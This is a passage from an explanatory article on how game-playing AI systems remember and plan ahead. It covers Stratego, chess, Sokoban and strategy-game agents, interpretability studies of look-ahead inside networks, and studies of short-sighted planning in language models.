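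DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games online. Sokota and colleagues argue that most of those opponents were far below the top level. They also report that DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship.

### How Ataraxos judges hidden pieces

In July 2025, Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which he knew would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees. *Nature* published the result of the Niemeijer match on 1 October 2026.

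Ataraxos receives a list of the last 32 moves, which is even shorter than DeepNash's. A Stratego game lasts around 1,000 turns, so the list covers about 3% of the game. But Ataraxos also receives a summary of the whole game so far. For every piece, the summary records where it started and whether it has ever threatened an enemy piece, fled from one, protected a neighbor or passed up a chance to attack. It also records where and how pieces were captured.

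This summary compensates for a 32-move window that the finite-window theorems would not cover. A hidden piece keeps its rank for the whole game, and a piece that sits still may reveal nothing for hundreds of moves. If an enemy piece fled from a known 7 on move 100, that is still a clue to its rank on move 600. Sokota and colleagues chose the summary's features by hand, so any clue they left out is lost after 32 moves. They found that the network for hidden pieces did much better, for the same computing power, when it learned directly from the sequence of moves. The same change did not help the move-choosing network enough to justify the extra computation.

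Ataraxos chooses a move in several steps:

1. A *belief network*, trained on the program's games against itself, generates possible ranks for the opponent's hidden pieces. Likelier arrangements come up more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements, with its move network choosing for both sides. In the match it used 1,000 such continuations, each 40 ply deep.
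3. A value estimate scores the position at the end of each continuation, and the program averages the scores for each candidate.
4. The program shifts probability towards the moves that scored well, with a penalty for straying too far from the move network's original policy. It then draws its move at random from the result.

Sokota and colleagues measured what several of these parts contribute, using Elo ratings, where a difference of 70 points means an expected score of about 60%:

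| Version of Ataraxos | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| Full search, as in the match | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |
| Search 10 ply deep instead of 40 | 2,189 | 2,165–2,215 |
| Beliefs that assume random play by the opponent | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
| No penalty for straying from the move network | 1,733 | 1,701–1,761 |

Performance fell by 70 points when the learned beliefs were replaced and by 29 when the search depth was cut by three-quarters. The intervals overlap, so the comparison doesn't establish which matters more. It also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the move network kept its record of the game in every version. The fall to 1,733 happened because, without the penalty, the search exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. The belief network has a similar weakness because it learned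 from opponents that play like Ataraxos. Its designers added noise during training to help it cope better with unfamiliar play.

Human players said that Ataraxos moved in ways that made its pieces hard to identify and that it played well when it knew less than its opponent. They also noticed that it kept its Scouts much longer than people do. Scouts can cross the board to test an unknown piece, so keeping them may help it identify pieces later, but the players' observation doesn't confirm that this is the reason. Gabriele Farina, one of its designers, says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that when its most valuable piece is exposed, the program doesn't overreact or give away its secrets as a person might.

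A network can play well without search even when information is hidden. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, the move network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information, rewarded only for winning or losing. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

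### What a language model carries from move to move

A language model that plays a game chooses each move based on the text in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Playing usually doesn't change the model's weights, so it can use information from earlier in the game only if that information is given to it as text. When the record of the game no longer fits in the window, the surrounding software can drop the oldest turns, replace them with a summary, or let the model save notes and read them back.

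Dropping old turns recreates the corridor problem. A summary can avoid it, but whoever writes the summary must choose what to keep before knowing what will matter. "Walked down an empty corridor" is accurate but omits the sign. The risk grows when each summary replaces the last. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten. Notes avoid repeated rewriting, but they work only if the model records the right fact, reads it at the right time and detects when it is out of date.

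*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2025) tests two kinds of memory in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its agent, EpicStar, has a working memory of four past observations, taken 24 frames apart, so the model can see how the situation is changing. It also has a store of 4,592 moments from five games that a hand-written program won. When the current situation resembles a stored one, the agent can reuse the action from that moment.

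EpicStar won more often than an earlier agent that relies on running summaries. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo against the game's level 6 opponent, EpicStar won 15% of its games and the earlier agent won about 8%. Using GPT-4 Turbo at level 5, they won 75% and 60%. The difference may not come from remembering the game in progress, because EpicStar's store contains examples of winning play from other games, which could help an agent on their own.

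Another comparison comes closer to testing memory of the current game. With GPT-4o mini at level 6, EpicStar won 12 of 40 games (30%), and 7 of 40 (17.5%) without the step in which the model reads its working memory and proposes new actions. Chance could easily produce that gap, and the gap at level 5 was smaller (67.5% against 60%). Removing the step also removed the model's fresh reasoning, leaving the agent to copy stored actions. A cleaner test would remove only the four past observations and let the model keep reasoning.

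### The rival that the agent did not check

Language models can also miss information that is available throughout the game. In the strategy game *Civilization VI*, players build empires over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways, including through culture, religion or diplomacy. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes CivBench, a test in which language models play the game through 76 software tools.

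In one game the agent had a dominant trade network, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. Meanwhile, French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent recognized the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop it. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305, but France still won.

The developer attributes such failures to what he calls the "sensorium effect". A person playing the game sees the map, the moving units and the notifications at once, while the agent sees only the results of the tools it calls. Its general overview is four lines of text about its own empire. The agent does not know about even an enemy soldier two tiles from one of its cities until it asks for a list of units.

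This points to a failure to look rather than a short memory. The agent could have checked France's progress at any point without recalling anything from a hundred turns earlier. Perfect recall of its earlier tool calls would not have helped if none of them had returned that information. In a second game that fits the same explanation, France spread its religion for 76 turns while the agent built up its science, although the agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

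Other evidence suggests that language models can improve at choosing what to ask. In Collaborative Battleship, a "captain" questions a teammate to find hidden ships. *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (MIT News, 2026; also published by MIT EECS) reports that models did better when they carefully weighed where the ships might be on each turn. With this method, much smaller models finished in fewer turns than leading ones.

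The two *Civilization* games had no control condition, so memory may still have played some part. An instruction to check on rivals can lose its influence as a long record builds up after it, even if the text remains in the context window. Testing two changes separately over many games would help show whether memory mattered. One would add rivals' cultural and religious progress to every overview without changing the agent's memory, and the other would enlarge the memory without changing the tools. If the only problem was that the agent failed to look, only the first change should make it notice France sooner.

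## Planning inside networks that move without searching

A network that takes the whole board as input can choose a strong move in a single pass through its layers, without explicit search. One explanation is that training has stored patterns in its weights, such as the arrangements of pieces in which a knight sacrifice near the king tends to win, and the network only has to recognize them. The other is that its layers compute which moves would follow in this particular position and use them to choose the current move. In that case, the network would have a look-ahead depth of its own.

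A network can choose the same move whether or not it plans ahead, so watching it play isn't enough to tell whether it does. Researchers have had to examine the networks' internal workings and alter them.

### Grandmaster strength without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a strong chess player that does not search. They used Stockfish to score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, which produced about 15 billion scores. They trained a transformer to predict these scores. To play, the program uses the network to score each legal move and chooses the one with the highest score.

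The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299, possibly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The network can't have memorized most of the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. It could still rely on stored patterns, because a general pattern also applies to new positions. Solving a puzzle requires a sequence of correct moves, but the network receives the new position before each one and only has to rank the available moves, so accurate estimates are enough, as in take-or-invest. Stockfish produced the training scores by searching, so the network learned to reproduce the results of search, though not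 necessarily by searching.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while holding the parameter count fixed. More layers allow more steps of computation, which an internal look-ahead would need. Networks with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and networks with 16 layers solved 81.3%, but the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, and going from 16 to 32 layers brought no further gain. The overall improvement fits internal look-ahead, but extra layers can also help a network recognize more complicated patterns.

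The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. In one position it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and both options received the highest possible score. With no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch from one winning plan to another and never complete either. Even a network that calculated both checkmates could fail this way, because the training scores did not distinguish a quick win from a slow one and so gave no basis for choosing the shorter. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were almost certain to win, so the Lichess games included a little help from search.

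### Disturbing one square at a time

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for future moves inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. The full engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, but they studied only the network that suggests its moves. This network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers, or *activations*, for each of the 64 squares. Components called *attention heads* carry information between squares.

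In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's later move should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*:

1. They made a small change to the position, such as moving one piece, so that the knight move no longer worked.
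2. They ran the network on both positions and recorded its activations.
3. They ran it on the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. They let the remaining layers run as usual and measured how much the network's preference for the correct move fell.

The measure was the log odds of the correct move, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability the network gives to that move. A large fall in the log odds means that the replaced activations held information the network needed. In the example, replacing activations in the early layers had the largest effect at the square where the two positions differed. In the middle layers, the effect was largest at h4, where the rook would land, and in the last layers it was largest at g6, the square the knight was about to move to.

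The same pattern held across 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, disturbing the square of the player's next move after the present one lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The strongest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%. (That comparison leaves out the square of the present move and the altered square, which both matter for obvious reasons.)

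A stored pattern could also involve h4, for example if the network had learned to recognize an open line to the king. But Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the present one. When they cut only that connection, by setting a single number in the head to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to about 18%. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once had a much smaller effect.

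Other heads are each specific to one type of piece, linking a square to those that a knight, bishop or rook could reach from it. In the example, a rook head could carry the information that a rook on h4 would attack the king. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the matching heads from carrying information out of the later move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. The network therefore seems to use the later move's consequences as well as its location.

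They also trained a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the square of the present move, the probe identified the square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, which was the problem with OpenAI Five's decoders. Patching shows that some information affects the network's choice, but not what that information is. Using both methods gives much stronger evidence than using either alone.

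### What the puzzles leave out

Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5% of 900,000 puzzles. They dropped any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, because simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They also required that Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, and that the smaller network gave the opponent's reply a fairly high probability.

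These are positions where look-ahead is especially likely to be necessary and where Leela succeeds. We can't infer from the results how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games, or what it does when the opponent has several good replies. The experiments followed one sequence of moves at a time, so they did not test whether Leela compares several sequences.

The filtering favored sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually by capturing the piece there. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

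The best evidence of look-ahead inside Leela comes from moves that bring a short-term loss, but most of the puzzles with such moves have only two or three moves by the player. These puzzles don't show that a network can work through a sacrifice like AlphaZero's, whose full benefit appeared only after 15 or 20 moves.

### How far ahead and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles and found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move. This counts both sides' moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth, including the present one. The probe's accuracy at that distance was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz suggests that seven moves is close to the limit.

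The effect depended more on the type of position than on distance alone. When a player moved, the opponent replied, and the player moved again, the square of the player's second move mattered most if the reply had captured the piece that had just moved. It mattered least if the second move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. This pattern seemed to hold whether the exchange came at the start of the puzzle or several moves into it. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was also more important when the line ended in checkmate, while a different head was more important in longer lines without checkmate.

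Cruz then tested 609 positions in which Leela was roughly evenly split between two good first moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it weighs the consequences of both moves. Jenner and colleagues had tested only single lines.

But Cruz says his results can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned many patterns that each extend several moves ahead, with attention heads that serve particular kinds of exchange. It would then hold information about future moves and use it to choose its next move, even without a general method for working through unfamiliar sequences.

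In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found that a newer Leela network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. They broke the network into small components that respond to recognizable board features, such as the squares a bishop can reach, and switched components off to trace which ones contributed to each candidate move.

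In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a more cautious pawn capture. The network had the information it needed for the checkmate, but according to their analysis, some of its components placed too much weight on defense.

### Winning moves that the network finds and then drops

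The same thing happens in thousands of other positions. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. For each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and read out the move the network would then choose. This showed how its choice changed from layer to layer.

In some puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. In a larger collection of 8,648 difficult forgotten puzzles, the network chose a quiet move (neither a check nor a capture) over the winning one 68.3% of the time. Almost half of those puzzles ended in a forced checkmate.

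Some of these early answers could be luck. The middle layers play poorly, with ratings of around 1,000 compared with 2,268 for the full network. They also tend to favor captures and checks, so a puzzle whose solution is a check would sometimes look solved for the wrong reason. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same general pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the network's final processing step.

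A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safety. The later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this caused the mistakes, they used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the network runs, to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats.

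This recovered 71.7% of the difficult forgotten puzzles. On the general set, it raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Random patterns helped far less.

The result shows that the network's caution was hurting its play, but not that steering restored answers it had already found. Steering also led the network to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive would help with many of them, whether or not it had already computed the solution. The claim that look-ahead was working normally rests mainly on the patching and probing.

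The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela's move network learns to predict how often a full search would visit each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to prefer the solution. They attribute the mistakes to cautious play, which usually works in the positions that do appear and carries over to the rare ones where it fails.

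A network can therefore look ahead internally without the result determining its move. If it passes up a sacrifice, it may still have found the later payoff.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

Networks that play Sokoban can continue a plan from one move to the next, which chess networks usually can't do because they start afresh with each position. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level impossible to finish.

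In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network for this game with a grid-shaped memory that matches the board. The network updates this memory three times before each step. It learns from rewards alone, with no search procedure or model of the rules. It solves more levels when it has extra time before its first step, which suggests that it plans but doesn't prove it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for calling this behavior planning. The network must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

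They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes that used the network's memory did far better than probes that used only the visible board. The work on OpenAI Five's decoders lacked such a comparison. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

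The network also built its routes in a way that resembled a search, extending several at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it first planned a short, blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. The plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps before starting.

To test whether the plans affected behavior, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then changed its memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never used" and the start of the long route with the direction needed to follow it. Depending on the layer they changed, the player took the long route in 90–99% of levels. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 28–34%. Changes meant to make the player push a box along a longer route succeeded in 56–81% of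 levels, compared with 4–32% for random changes.

These were simple levels designed for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same type of network on hard levels that a greedy player can't solve. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the network followed the change 49% of the time. It often didn't make pushes that would obviously trap the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

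Changing the player's own planned path had much less effect, working in only 7% of cases, even though a probe could predict that path fairly well. The difference from Bush and colleagues' results may be because they changed several squares along a route, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square and left the rest of the old plan in place.

### Is it a search?

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which they define as generating several possible plans, evaluating each one and choosing the best. They found strong evidence that the network has plans, but could not find any place where it stored a value for each alternative. The thinking time it needed also did not match the amount of work a standard search algorithm would do. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

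*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation of how a network trained to play Sokoban can revise its plans. Parts of the network's memory store the direction in which a box will move from each square. Learned connections extend these directions one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from goals. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for another route to form. The network seems able to backtrack in this way without scoring every complete plan separately.

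A network that had only memorized board patterns would have trouble with much larger boards. After the researchers in the 2024 study replaced the network's fixed-size output, it could solve some levels that had more boxes and were three to four times as large as those in its training. But it solved only 64 of the 484 levels that were bigger in both dimensions, and it failed on simple zigzag levels once they reached 16 squares across, no matter how much computation time it had.

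### Pacing to gain time

The network sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) conclude that most of these loops give the network time to improve its plan before it makes a move it can't undo.

The rewards make looping worthwhile. Placing a box on a target earns 1 point, and finishing the level earns 10. As in take-or-invest, taking the quick reward can mean losing the larger one, because a box placed too early may block the others. In levels that the network solved only with six extra thinking steps, it placed the first box about four steps too soon when it didn't have them. A four-step loop lowers the score by 0.4 points, so ignoring discounting, it raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

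Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 loops, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. On the hard levels, they then compared steps inside loops with other steps taken at the same point in a level. They measured the quality of a plan by how well it predicted what the network went on to do, on a scale from 0 to 100%:

| | During loops | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the plan at the start | 51% | 68% |
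| Improvement per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

Loops tended to start when the plan was poor, and the plan then improved faster than usual. This could be a coincidence, since a poor plan has more room to improve. The experiments that changed the network's thinking time are more convincing. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

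The original network could not stand still, so walking in a loop was its only way to gain time. To test whether training rewarded this looping, researchers trained new networks that could wait, with a penalty between 0.05 and the full 0.1 points. The lower the penalty, the more the networks waited, while the total number of steps spent waiting or looping stayed about the same. If the loops had all been accidental, waiting would not have replaced them. Some loops remained, so a small share may well be accidental.

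Pacing is a short-term loss, and its benefit never appears on the board. Even someone who watches the whole level sees the player return to its starting point with no boxes moved, because only the plan in the network's memory has changed. The network also walks in circles until time runs out when a level has become impossible to finish, and those loops have no benefit.

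## Language models as game players

A language model also works one step at a time, adding a *token*, which is a word or part of a word, at each step. Its basic training rewards only accurate prediction of the next token, but the effective horizon can be longer because the model predicts later tokens using activations that it computed at earlier ones. If a prediction is poor, training traces the error back through those activations. Training can therefore strengthen a calculation at one token because it helps to predict another token twenty words later.

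### Choosing the rhyme before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports this kind of preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Researchers broke the model's activations into components that respond to recognizable concepts, and found that components for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

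When the researchers suppressed those components, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added components for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which broke the rhyme. The planned word influenced the words before it, much as changing the route altered the Sokoban network's steps. But the plan covered only one short line, and no opponent could interfere with it.

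Earlier evidence was weaker. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, gave two reasons why an early calculation can help with a later token. The model may have made it specifically for the later token ("pre-caching"), or it may have been useful at the time and happened to help again later ("breadcrumbs"). They trained models in a way that stopped errors on later tokens from adjusting earlier calculations, so the models could not learn to pre-cache. An artificial task gave clear evidence of pre-caching. The results on ordinary text fitted breadcrumbs better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

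### Search trees in written reasoning

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. In a game, this reasoning often includes explicit look-ahead, such as "if I play here, the opponent must block there". *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this look-ahead affects the move the model plays.

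The study used four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Models have probably seen far less of this game in training than of chess, so they are less likely to rely on remembered play.

Chen and colleagues ran a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 models. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete reasoning traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree, with the model's candidate moves at the first level, the opponent's replies at the second, and so on. A person did the same for 140 traces. The person's trees had the same maximum depth as GPT-5's for 98.6% of these traces and were identical for 75%.

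The average maximum depth was 1.78 ply, which is the model's own move and often, but not always, the opponent's reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 ply. Earlier research inferred from people's moves that they looked 4 to 6 ply ahead in the same game. The figure for language models counts only what they wrote down, so the comparison is rough.

Models that searched more tended to win more. For example, GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, though the weights were the same. The benefit seemed to come from considering more candidate moves. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates, search depth no longer helped predict a model's win rate. The comparison included only 14 models, and those that considered more candidates also tended to look deeper, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from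 depth.

### Predicting the move from the tree

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which candidate each model would choose. They scored a position by counting each side's unblocked twos, threes and fours in a line, and how close its pieces were to the center. They compared three ways of using those scores:

- The full-tree model treats the written tree as a depth-limited search, scoring the last position in each line and carrying the scores back.
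- The myopic model scores only the position immediately after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper.
- The discount model gives each position a value of (1 − γ) times its own score plus γ times the value carried back from deeper moves.

In the discount model, γ measures how much the written look-ahead counts, not how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic model, and 1 gives the full-tree model.

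Suppose that move A scores 3 when the model plays it but −5 after the opponent's best reply, while move B scores 1 and then 0. Each model of choice turns the values V into probabilities, so the chance of A is exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]:

| Model of choice | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Discount, γ = 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 65% |
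| Discount, γ = 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Full-tree (γ = 1) | −5 | 0 | 0.7% |

A player that writes down the opponent's strong reply and still chooses moves like A will fit the myopic model better. This was the usual pattern. The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. When the two predicted different moves, the myopic model was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree model on 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every language model.

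The scoring method could have caused this result. If the scores reflect only short-term features, applying them to deeper positions might add noise. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with more general features, and the myopic model still fitted better. This time γ was zero for 10 of the 13 language models, 0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at its two settings, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In the example above, a γ of 0.44 is enough to make B the likelier choice, so deeper moves may have mattered somewhat to a few of the models.

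The "myopic" model is less short-sighted than its name suggests, because the value it gives a position falls if the opponent has three in a line and threatens to win next turn. The language models that gave more weight to such threats won more often. TD-Gammon 1.0 looked no further ahead than the myopic model and still played close to the level of leading experts. The four-in-a-row result therefore concerns look-ahead depth, and a player with the same depth but better estimates of each position's value could still act for a distant payoff.

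### Removing parts of the reasoning

A formula can predict a model's moves without describing how the model chose them. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of the written reasoning from three models and made each model choose again, with no chance to reason further. The table gives the share of turns on which the move changed, with one figure for each model:

| Text left out | Reasoning about the chosen move | Reasoning about the most-discussed alternative |
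|---|---|---|
| The final decision and everything about that move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that look one ply ahead | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but also keeping deeper paragraphs | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision from the written reasoning changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns, but deleting everything about the chosen move often changed it. Restoring the paragraphs that looked one ply ahead brought back the original move almost every time, and restoring deeper ones added little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of each candidate drives the choice.

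However, a paragraph that counts as one ply deep can contain the result of deeper analysis. Suppose a model works through four moves and then writes, "So this square looks strong." That sentence names only the candidate move, so the experiment would keep it while deleting the analysis behind it. The model could then repeat its choice without that analysis. A stronger test would change the deeper moves before the model reaches its conclusion, then let it continue reasoning.

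A language model's written reasoning may also leave out part of its computation. Leela's network holds information about future moves without writing anything, and a language model might do the same. The study covers one game and models from 2025 or earlier, and it excludes several of the strongest models of that time because their full reasoning was hidden.

If these models do ignore their deeper look-ahead, that may sometimes be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's representation of the board could become less reliable with each move it looks ahead. Relying on the nearest positions would then avoid the compounding errors that made longer planning worse in experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

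### Judging each step by its immediate appeal

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined short-sighted choices in a task without an opponent. A model had to answer questions by following links through a network of facts, and some answers were several links away. The paper compared three ways of choosing a path, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The first always took the link with the best immediate score. The second, *beam search*, kept several of the best-scoring partial paths. The third simulated short continuations before choosing.

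As the answer moved further away, accuracy fell quickly for the two methods that relied on immediate scores and more slowly for look-ahead. Those two methods often went wrong at the first step by choosing a link that looked good but led away from the answer. All three methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all three failed when the researchers forced a bad one.

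Wang and colleagues also prove that a beam of any fixed width can discard the best path at the first step. In the take-or-invest example, suppose the player keeps the three best partial paths and has three ways to take +1. Those three fill the beam, so the player discards the investment, at −1, before its payoff of 10 arrives.

They also prove that a single step of look-ahead can be enough to avoid such failures in some environments. It would not be enough in take-or-invest with a ten-step delay unless the player also had a good value estimate. Wang and colleagues report that their look-ahead method often let Llama 3.1 8B outperform the much larger GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning.

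Wang and colleagues define language-model reasoning as choosing the action with the best local score, and their proofs allow scores that leave out future consequences. Their results therefore do not establish that all language-model reasoning is short-sighted. The same one-step choice would be optimal if the score were an exact value function. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model's scores account for later consequences.

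### Parks and empires

In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) had agents run a simulated park by taking one action a day, such as building a ride or hiring staff. They compared the final value of each park with the best that people had achieved. GPT-5 reached 8.80% of the human score in the easy version, which lasts 50 days, and 4.44% in the medium version, which lasts 100. People built more valuable parks with the extra time, but the language models generally did not.

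Some models paid for research that they never used. Models other than GPT-5 researched an improved roller coaster in 14 games, but in 13 of them they never built it because it was too expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent over 40% of their turns waiting.

Game length may not explain the whole drop. The medium version also requires players to research better attractions before building them, which is easy to do badly in a game of any length. GPT-5's results varied, with spreads of 8.49 and 4.01 percentage points around its two averages. After 100 days of practice, the gap between its scores was much smaller (8.70% and 6.52%). The agents also saw only their last five states and actions, so they could lose track of what they were saving for. A version that changed only the number of days would show the effect of game length more clearly.

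To test look-ahead more directly, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also gave GPT-5 Nano, a small model, a perfect simulator and let it compare five possible four-day futures before acting. Its score in the medium version rose from 0.44% to 1.60%. In the easy version, its score rose from 0.29% to 0.96% with the perfect simulator but fell to 0.06% when a language model predicted the outcomes instead. Look-ahead helped only when the predictions were good, and even with perfect four-day predictions, the agent scored far below people.

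*SAGA* (Jin, Chen et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in a game modeled on *Civilization*. Language-model players react too strongly to urgent events, such as an approaching army, and neglect granaries and marketplaces, whose benefits come slowly. Unlike the CivBench agent, which missed a distant threat because it never checked for it, these players receive the full state of the game and still spend too little on the future.

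Jin and colleagues' system writes a separate plan for each area of the game, so that an attack can change the military plan without canceling construction in the cities. It was the only system significantly ahead of all five language-model rivals in city development. It also had better descriptions of the map and regular feedback on its goals, so separate planning may explain only part of the improvement.

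### Telling the player how long the game lasts

A prompt can change a language model's objective horizon without changing its weights. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro play repeated economic games. One was a *Cournot game*, in which players choose quantities and each unit earns less as the total quantity rises. In a two-player version, a player who chose quantity x earned x(15 − X), where X was the total.

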